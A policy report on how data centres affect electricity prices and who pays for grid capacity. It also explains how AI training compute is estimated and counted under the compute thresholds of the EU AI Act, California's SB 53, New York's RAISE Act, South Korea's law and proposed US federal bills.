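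Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates that data centres accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the $16.4 billion total in the July 2026 auction, its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive. Over the last four auctions, the figure was $29.4 billion, or 46%. In the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres was due to sites that developers hadn't yet built, Utility Dive reported.

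These are the best available measurements of data centres' effect on costs, but they don't measure household bills. PJM (2026) points out that customers whose suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts don't pay the auction price. Businesses also pay a large share of the costs. But a temporary price cap has held costs down. According to Techstrong.it, PJM said the July price would have been $554.72 without the cap.

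Companies aren't building power plants fast enough, even though high prices should encourage them to. New plants would eventually bring prices down. The July auction secured 138,318 megawatts, short of PJM's reliability standard. New Jersey's investigators think investors are wary because nobody knows how much data centre demand will appear or how PJM will change its market rules. The price cap protects customers but probably also makes new plants slightly less attractive to investors.

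Utilities often divide the cost of high-voltage transmission lines by how much power each customer uses when the whole system is busiest. Texas bases large customers' charges on just four 15-minute peaks a year, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year but correctly predicts those peaks and drops to 10 megawatts during them pays as if it were a 10-megawatt customer, and other customers make up the difference.

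A flexible data centre is supposed to cut its use at the peak, and doing so reduces the need for new power plants. But it doesn't lower the cost of existing lines, and use during four quarter-hours is a poor measure of who needs those lines. SB 6 requires regulators to review this formula and change the rules by the end of 2026.

Other customers may have to pay for plants and lines that nobody uses. A utility might build a $500 million substation and power line for a data centre and plan to recover the money over 40 years. If the developer leaves after ten, or never builds the second half of the site, the utility will ask its other customers to pay most of the remaining cost. Bad forecasts increase this risk. In Texas, developers had asked for 474 gigawatts of connections by August 2026, over five times the state's record demand, so most of these projects won't be built as planned.

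Martin and Peskoe (2025), in the Harvard Law School study *Extracting Profits from the Public*, argue that utilities have little reason to guard against this. Regulators let utilities earn a profit on what they build, so utilities gain from optimistic forecasts. Many also sign special contracts with data centres and ask regulators to keep them secret. Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 regulatory cases and doubt utilities' claims that other customers are protected. They also say those claims are almost impossible to check, because dividing a utility's costs between customers depends on disputed assumptions. Their study is strong evidence that costs can shift to the public, but it doesn't establish how much has shifted.

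### Can large customers lower rates?

Data centers can lower what other customers pay for the grid when it has spare capacity. Much of a utility's spending goes on lines and plants that cost the same however much electricity flows through them. A new data center helps pay for these, so everyone else's share falls.

A 2025 study by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 generally saw average retail prices fall after inflation. In North Dakota, where data centres helped push demand up by almost 40%, the real price fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Another 2025 study, by the consultancy E3, found that the Amazon data centres it examined paid utilities more than they cost to serve. Amazon commissioned that study, so its findings call for some caution.

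Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. In 2024, its legislature's research commission found that they were paying their full share of costs. But it expected further growth to add between $14 and $37 a month, in today's money, to the typical home's electricity bill by 2040, because the state would need so many new power plants and power lines.

The American studies disagree mainly because they cover different periods. The Berkeley data end in 2024, before PJM customers began paying the higher capacity prices in June 2025. Many grids had spare capacity in those years, but it is now running out where developers most want to build. A state with idle power plants could still lower its rates by attracting a data centre, but the next large one in PJM will probably raise rates there.

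### Who would have to pay

Politicians of both parties now say that data centres should cover their own costs, but not all of their proposals would make this mandatory.

| Measure | Smallest site covered | What the data centre pays for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge, March 2026 | None | Its own generation and transmission | No |
| H.R. 9340, House bill | 100 MW | Generation, transmission and local network upgrades | No, states need only consider it |
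| GRID Savings Act, Senate bill | 150 MW | Certain transmission upgrades | Yes, if it becomes law |
| Special state tariffs | Usually about 50 MW | Varies by state | Yes |

The White House launched the pledge with seven large technology companies and expanded it in July (Patel, 2026, *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*). It now has 200 signatories, including utilities and Republican governors, but a company that breaks it faces only bad publicity, and Latitude Media concludes that the pledge has "no real teeth".

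H.R. 9340, which is meant to put the pledge into law, would only require state regulators to consider its standard, and they could then reject it. Its co-sponsor Gabe Evans said it "does not impose a federal mandate", according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026). The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which approved the bill by 52 votes to 0 in July, narrowed it to data centres, leaving out factories of the same size. The industry's trade group objected, with some justification, because a new substation for a factory costs other customers just as much.

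Senator Martin Heinrich's GRID Savings Act would go further by ordering FERC to write binding rules. Power plants have had to pay for the upgrades they need for two decades, and the bill would apply the same approach to very large customers, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act*. Those who fund extra transmission could use some of it in return. The bill would effectively exempt most of Texas, whose grid is largely outside FERC's control. (The new Jobs Act already makes large data centres pay for some upgrades.)

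State tariffs currently do the most to determine who pays for new supply. A tariff is a utility's official list of prices and terms, and customers can't opt out of it. Latitude Media counts 18 states with a tariff designed for data centres, split evenly between Democratic and Republican governors. The best ones, such as AEP Ohio's, address the problem of unused plants by making developers pay for most of the power they request, even if they use less.

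None of these measures fully solves the problem in PJM, where the biggest measured cost comes from the capacity auction. A data centre could pay for every wire and transformer it needs and still raise the price of capacity for the suppliers of 67 million people. Paying for new generation would help if the plant opened at the same time as the data centre, but plants usually take longer to build. Bowring's proposal of a separate auction for data centres would address the cause directly by making them pay for the extra capacity themselves. The industry prefers pledges, presumably because a separate auction would make new data centres in the region considerably more expensive.

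### The November 2026 ballots

On 3 November American voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures to restrict or oppose data centres, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that would have supported or allowed data centres. In the one exception, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

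These results probably overstate national opposition. Communities tend to hold such votes after a developer has made an unpopular proposal, 21 of the 40 votes were in Ohio, and nine were only advisory. Still, voters also favoured limits in all six local measures held earlier in the year, so the November results were not isolated.

The votes also don't show how much electricity bills mattered compared with other complaints. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, land use and local control, while *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution. Making developers pay for their power would address only some of these complaints. But a government that kept data centres running while it cut power to nearby homes would surely lose more of these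 votes.

### Should any data centre keep its power?

Rotating outages last for hours. A training cluster that stops for three hours loses about 0.03% of its computing time for the year, and a rival country gains almost nothing, but someone who relies on an oxygen machine at home may not survive. People who want priority for AI in a shortage appeal mainly to national security. They argue that if AI decides future military and economic power, a country can't let its best computers lose power whenever there is a heatwave. This is sound about AI's importance over several years, but not about outages this short.

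Training should therefore be among the first uses to lose power. Some data centres run services that people rely on minute by minute, such as routing emergency calls, processing card payments or holding the records a hospital needs during an operation, and people could die if these stopped suddenly. AI models that customers use directly fall in between. Most people can wait an hour for a chatbot, but a power company is less able to wait for a model that monitors its network for attacks.

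Most data centres that run vital services have batteries and diesel generators, so an operator can take them off the grid without stopping those services. Most homes have no such backup. SB 6's backup provision uses this difference well because it lets the owner choose between running generators and cutting use. But a site may store only a day or two of diesel, so in a shortage as long as the one in 2021, officials would have to decide which data centres get fuel deliveries or return to the grid first, and should rank them by the services they run.

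Since a grid operator can't see which services a data center runs, the simplest solution is to order the company to cut its power use by a set amount and let it choose what to stop, with heavy penalties if it doesn't make the cut. The company would need to agree with its customers beforehand on which services stop first, because half an hour before a blackout there wouldn't be time to negotiate with a customer such as a hospital.

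A few sites, such as a cluster that supports military operations during a war, may deserve priority for defence reasons. Federal law already lets the Energy Secretary designate such facilities individually, and the government could also require each one to have its own backup power. A blanket exemption for AI would mostly protect ordinary commercial training, and other customers would have to give up the power that AI data centres kept.

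## How is the compute used to train a model counted?

A data centre's electricity use indicates how much computing the site does, but not which models the computing is for, so a compute threshold needs a separate count. Developers estimate this count either from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of processors and how long they ran. For one well-documented model, the two estimates differ by about 16%. Deciding which computing to include in a model's total is harder than estimating the amount, and outsiders also have to guess figures that developers keep secret.

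### Counting from the model's design

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual formula for a model's training compute, C, is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 is the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, the computer multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. It then uses another multiplication and addition to trace the error back through the model, and another pair to work out how to change the parameter to improve the model.

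The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend this formula only for some large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into sections and sends each token through only a few of them. The other sections take up memory but do no arithmetic for that token, so only the parameters used for each token count towards the compute total.

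Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct count is 4.5 × 10^24 floating-point operations, less than half the European threshold of 10^25. Mistakenly counting all the parameters would give 9 × 10^25, nine times the threshold.

### Counting from the hardware

The other formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of processors, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the top speed of each processor, and U is utilisation, the average share of that speed they achieved. Utilisation is well below 100% because processors spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

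Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test of both formulas because Meta published an unusual amount about its training. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this dense model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The design formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the total Meta published.

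For the hardware formula, Meta's model card lists 30.84 million hours on H100 processors, equivalent to running 16,384 of them for 78 days. Meta used 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia gives the H100's top speed in that format as 989 trillion operations per second. At full speed, the processors would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%, and at 40% the total is 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

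That is about 16% more than the design formula gives. Part of the gap exists because the formula leaves out some smaller calculations, mainly those that compare each token with the others in the same passage. Nvidia's fuller count for this model is about 4.1 × 10^25 operations for the whole training run, which closes more than half of the gap. The rest is probably time that processors spent on later stages of training or idle after a fault. An average utilisation of 35% over all the reported hours would remove the gap.

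The gap makes no legal difference here, because both results are about four times the European threshold and less than half the 10^26 threshold in American laws. Other mistakes would matter more, such as using the model card's total of 39.3 million hours, which covers three models and would add 27% to the count for the largest one.

### What does it cost to reach a threshold?

*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, a 2024 post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, estimated that renting enough processors to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million, and that reaching 10^26 would cost about $104 million. Clark assumed H100s at $2 an hour, 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, then added 50% for bugs and other problems. Heim and Koessler assumed $1.80 an hour, made no allowance for problems, and got $7 million and $70 million.

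Large customers negotiate their prices privately, so an estimate for 2026 has to assume a price. The table uses $2 to $4 an hour for an H100. It starts from the amount of work Meta got from each processor-hour, which already reflects ordinary delays. It then assumes that 8-bit arithmetic would double that amount.

| Estimate | H100-hours to reach 10^25 | Cost of 10^25 | Cost of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
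| Clark, 2024 | 5.2 million | $10 million | $104 million |
| 2026, 8-bit arithmetic | 4.1 million | $8–16 million | $81–162 million |
| 2026, 16-bit arithmetic | 8.1 million | $16–32 million | $162–325 million |

These figures are rough, and a developer today would probably rent newer chips, which cost more per hour but do more work. The figures also leave out staff, data and the experiments that come before a big training run. Even so, it is likely that a well-funded start-up could afford to cross the European threshold, and that reaching 10^26 remains expensive for all but the largest companies.

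A very large site can reach either threshold quickly. At Meta's rate per processor, all of Colossus 2 could perform 10^25 operations in about five and a half hours and 10^26 in a little over two days.

### What has to be included?

The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, and the European Commission says in its guidelines that developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

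| Work | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Main training run | Yes |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes, including after release |
| Generating training data that stays private | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models that the developer merges into this one | Yes |
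| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs this one learns from | No |
| Training separate models that score this one's answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

The main run, usually called pre-training, is the simplest item to count. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the better ones. Generating the attempts can take more compute than adjusting the model. The Commission's instructions don't mention the attempts specifically, but its rule on private training data seems to cover them. Under that rule, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

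Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training, because it doesn't need the backward pass used to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generated a trillion tokens of private training data, that would add about 8 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of Llama's training total.

Merging models can produce one that exceeds the threshold without any new training. If a developer averages the parameters of two separately trained models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations, the merged model is counted as having taken 1.2 × 10^25.

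How to count failed runs is less clear. If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the computing done before that copy was saved contributed to the final model and should count. Computing lost in the crash contributed nothing to the model, so under the Commission's general rule it probably doesn't count, even if the developer paid for a lot of it.

Leaving out safety tests is sensible, because counting them would give developers near the threshold a reason to test less. The exclusion for distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, is harder to defend. A small model may get much of its ability from a model that took 10^26 operations to train, but its developer counts only the compute used to train the small model and to generate any private data.

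Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that only pre-training should count. They said that the research linking compute to performance was based on pre-training, and that later training usually added only about 1% to the total. Excluding a small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was 14%. They also thought it impractical to recount compute every time someone fine-tuned a model. Their point about size is now much weaker because developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did then. The practical objection is still a good one, and the Commission addresses it with a separate rule for other companies that modify a model.

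### Estimates before training ends

A developer must estimate the total compute before starting the main run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, even though the model doesn't exist yet. In the notification, the developer gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains the method. The Commission considers this feasible because companies have to reserve processors long before a large run.

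A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total, including after release. The Commission treats all later work by the same developer as part of the same model. For example, a model released after 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training would cross the threshold if its developer later used another 2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning.

The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This tolerance would easily cover the gap between the two Llama estimates. But a developer who honestly reports 8 × 10^24 might have used 1.04 × 10^25, so the threshold is less precise in practice than it looks in the law.

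The Commission has said it will revise the guidelines when experience or technology requires. According to LexisNexis, its priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold itself (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). However, Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

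### When another company modifies the model

Companies often fine-tune models that others have trained. Under the Commission's one-third rule, such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Even fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens would use less than 0.1% of the original compute.

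The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed limit would apply to minor changes to large models but miss substantial changes to small ones.

If a company can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original model took, and that model is classed as posing systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This is stricter than the normal rule for any model above the 10^25 threshold. For Llama, it would be roughly a quarter of the true limit, so developers who keep their totals secret can subject companies that build on their models to a stricter limit.

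The Commission admits that few modifications may currently reach the one-third compute threshold. The more serious problem is that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, which greatly raises the risk but adds little compute. The threshold is only "indicative", and the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore still act against a small but dangerous change, but the company responsible would have had little warning from the threshold.

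### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. The European approach is similar, but the California Act doesn't mention synthetic data or merged models and states no margin of error. A developer who generates a lot of private training data could therefore reach different totals for the same model in California and Europe.

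California also has no one-third rule. One could read the Act as counting the original training run toward the total for a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. Even a light modification of a model above the 10^26 threshold would then produce another model above the threshold, though lawmakers probably didn't intend this.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10^26 threshold and an added test that the compute cost more than $100 million. A cost test is harder to apply than a count of operations, because two companies can pay very different prices for the same work. This version also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, which would have addressed a gap that the European guidelines leave open. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December with an agreement on amendments that would bring it much closer to California's law.

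### Why outsiders' estimates are uncertain

Few leading developers now publish as much as Meta did in 2024, so researchers have to estimate compute from partial information. Epoch AI uses the design formula when it knows a model's parameters and training tokens, and the hardware formula when it knows the processors and the length of the run. When it has neither, it looks at reported costs or compares the model's test results with those of models whose compute is known. Comparing test results is the weakest method, because a developer with better techniques can get the same results from less compute.

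Even an outsider with good information about the hardware can still be very unsure of the total. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that a company trained a model on 25,000 H100s for 90 days. The total is 5.8 × 10^25 operations if the company used 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, and 1.9 × 10^26 if it used 8-bit arithmetic at 50%. An outsider couldn't tell whether the model exceeded the American threshold, and would also have to guess how much of the 90 days went on experiments. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples, which would put Llama 3.1 405B at 5.5 × 10^25, nearly 50% more than Meta's figure.

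Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence. It expects the best to be within about a factor of three of the true value, and the most speculative within about a factor of thirty. Since the European and American thresholds are only a factor of ten apart, a speculative estimate can show that a model is large but not which laws apply to it. Regulators, unlike outside researchers, can ask the developer for its records.

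### Why one operation is not like another

An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, because shorter numbers take less work. Nvidia also advertises double each of these speeds, but the higher figures apply only when the processor can skip many of the calculations. Clark points out that this shortcut generally doesn't help with training, and that readers can't tell this from the data sheet alone. An estimate that uses the wrong speed could therefore be off by a factor of four.

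The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of how many bits each number uses, and California counts integer as well as floating-point operations. This makes the rule simple and stops developers from lowering their totals by switching number formats. A model trained in 8-bit arithmetic has the same count as one trained in 16-bit arithmetic if the parameters and training data are the same.

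The disadvantage is that the same count can represent very different amounts of hardware and money. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation can reach 10^25 operations in half the processor time. Rounding errors may make the model learn slightly less from each operation, but developers have found ways to keep that loss small, such as using longer numbers for the most sensitive steps.

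## Which laws use a compute threshold, and what does crossing it require?

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which puts it above the European Union's main threshold but below those of California, New York and South Korea. A developer who releases a new model of that size in Europe must notify the European Commission, test the model for large-scale risks and report serious incidents, but has no duties under California's frontier AI law. The laws also differ in the legal effect of crossing their thresholds.

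### Definitions, presumptions and reports

California's law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer of such a model can't avoid the law's duties by proving that the model is harmless, and the state can't apply the law to a more dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

European regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer may present evidence that it doesn't. Regulators may also apply the same classification to a model below the threshold if they have evidence that it poses such a risk.

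Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, a company that crossed the compute threshold only had to tell the government what it was building and how it had tested the model. It didn't need permission to continue.

How a law uses a compute threshold matters most when the threshold covers the wrong models. Under a reporting rule, the developer of a harmless model loses some time on paperwork. If the threshold defines which models the law covers, the mistake lasts until someone changes the law. A presumption lets officials correct mistakes case by case, but they need staff who can judge the evidence, and developers get less certainty. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who argue in *Beyond FLOPs* that compute is a poor measure of danger, still think a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

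### American rules that came and went

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a fairly small model trained on such data might help someone design a pathogen.

Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the thresholds were to apply only until officials had consulted further and settled the technical conditions. The department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked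 the order in January 2025.

California's SB 1047 would have gone much further. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and some expensive modified versions of them. Developers would have had to assess the risks, put reasonable safeguards in place and submit to outside audits before release, according to the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that the bill placed duties on compute providers and auditors.

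Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a focus on size risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". Although these objections seem to apply to compute thresholds in general, exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold but does not ban the release of dangerous models. He was probably more concerned about the duties attached to the threshold, and the industry's opposition to them, than about the threshold itself.

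In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies based in a group of allied countries were largely exempt, as were models whose weights anyone could download. The threshold helped define which exports were controlled, rather than which models needed safety tests. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

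A Treasury Department rule on investment in Chinese technology has lasted longer. Since 2 January 2025 it has prohibited certain American investments in companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological. Investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals involving systems above 10^23. The rule binds the investor instead of the developer, so an American fund has to find out how much compute a Chinese start-up used. If the start-up won't say, the fund may not be able to tell whether the deal is prohibited or only has to be reported.

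### The European Union's two thresholds

The AI Act places some duties on every developer (or "provider") of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on providers of models with systemic risk. Compute helps identify both groups, but in different ways.

The lower figure, 10^23 operations, comes from the Commission's 2025 guidelines, not the Act. The Commission treats a model above it as general-purpose if the model can generate text, speech, images or video. The figure is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech would not normally qualify, because it can't perform a wide range of tasks. At the prices estimated earlier for 8-bit training, 10^23 operations would cost about $80,000 to $160,000, so the developers of models above the threshold include many small companies and some university laboratories.

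Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 51 of the Act contains the higher figure. Its legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Since that is hard to judge before a model exists, the Act presumes that a model meets the test once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that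 it will.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Act lists the factors the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the quality of the data, test results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. This power could be useful against a widely used model distilled from a much larger one.

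#### Can a provider contest the presumption?

A provider can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception that doesn't pose systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The provider must wait at least six months after a designation to ask for another assessment, and must give new and detailed reasons.

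No provider seems to have publicly contested the presumption. One could have done so privately, since the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish the arguments it receives. But leading developers have little reason to try, because they would have to persuade regulators that their newest model falls well short of the best models while marketing it to customers as one of them.

The procedure looks more useful to a company somewhat behind the leaders. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the earliest model on Epoch AI's list of those trained with more than 10^25 operations, and any model near that threshold was then among the most advanced in the world. A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations today can argue that the model is nowhere near the best. That argument gets stronger as the leading models improve, though the company still has to prepare the evidence and wait for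 an answer.

#### Duties above 10^25

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that look for dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay, with possible remedies;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyber attacks.

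The AI Act's duty to secure a model's infrastructure partly closes a gap in NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, which excludes data centres that a company runs only for itself. If Meta trained a model above 10^25 FLOP at such a site and offered it in Europe, the AI Act would still require Meta to secure the infrastructure.

The Act sets no fixed deadline for reporting an incident. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines by severity. Providers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A provider can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way, and the Commission may ask it for more information.

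#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model to do so. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

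The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so Llama 3.1 405B isn't yet subject to the full regime.

The Commission's power to withdraw a model makes the EU regime much stronger than a disclosure law. But providers don't need its approval before releasing a model, and it can act only against providers that fall under the Act.

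### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained on a broad data set with more than 10^26 operations, designed to produce general outputs and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report with each new release, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Act protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, meaning roughly the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

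Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. It must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and include summaries of its risk assessments in its transparency reports. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Each breach can cost it up to $1 million.

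A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales could therefore easily afford to train a model above the threshold but would not have to publish a framework.

California can hold companies to what they publish, but the Act sets no safety standard that a model must meet. A large developer could comply by writing a weak framework and following it. Anthropic, which supported the bill, called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" and acknowledged that it might miss some powerful models.

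### New York and other states

New York's RAISE Act originally used a test based partly on training cost. As amended on 27 March 2026, it uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and its $500 million revenue test, according to Rijo. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that in both states the revenue test applies only to large developers and isn't part of the definition of a frontier model.

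The main remaining difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Fines under New York's Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not take effect until January 2027.

Other states may adopt the same definition. Arizona legislators proposed a bill, HB 4098, with the compute, cost and distillation criteria from New York's original version. Members of Congress group Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws. Because California and New York agree on who is covered, a developer can mostly use one compute count and one framework for both. That gives other states a good reason to copy them instead of setting their own threshold.

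### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places extra safety duties on developers whose systems exceed a training-compute threshold set by presidential decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. It also requires that the system use the most advanced techniques and pose a serious and widespread risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights before the duties apply.

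These duties therefore apply only to systems that cross the threshold and also meet the extra conditions. The conditions protect developers of large but harmless systems. They also make it much less clear who is covered, because a developer can count operations but can only guess how the ministry will judge the risk. The duties do not apply to a system below the threshold, even if it is dangerous.

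A covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The largest administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The United Kingdom has no compute threshold in law. The voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the government published in May 2024, apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. They set no numerical threshold, so each company that joined decides which of its models qualify.

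### Three bills in Congress

The first of the current federal proposals grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that six members of the House released in June 2026. Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that the draft included a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the ban could override three state laws on frontier developers.

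In July the same members introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the line for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and, like California's law, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. The duties then rise with the company's size, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

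| Type of developer | Size test, over the previous 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Transparency report for each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration, reports of catastrophic risk |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

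Under the June draft, even the basic duties applied only to companies that met a revenue test. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without having any of these duties. The July bill removed that exemption. The post estimates that about five companies would be in the top group.

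The bill would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could have lasted up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. Ignoring an order could have cost $10 million a day. In return, the bill would have barred states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covered. Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targeted.

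The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). Trahan has since revised it without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

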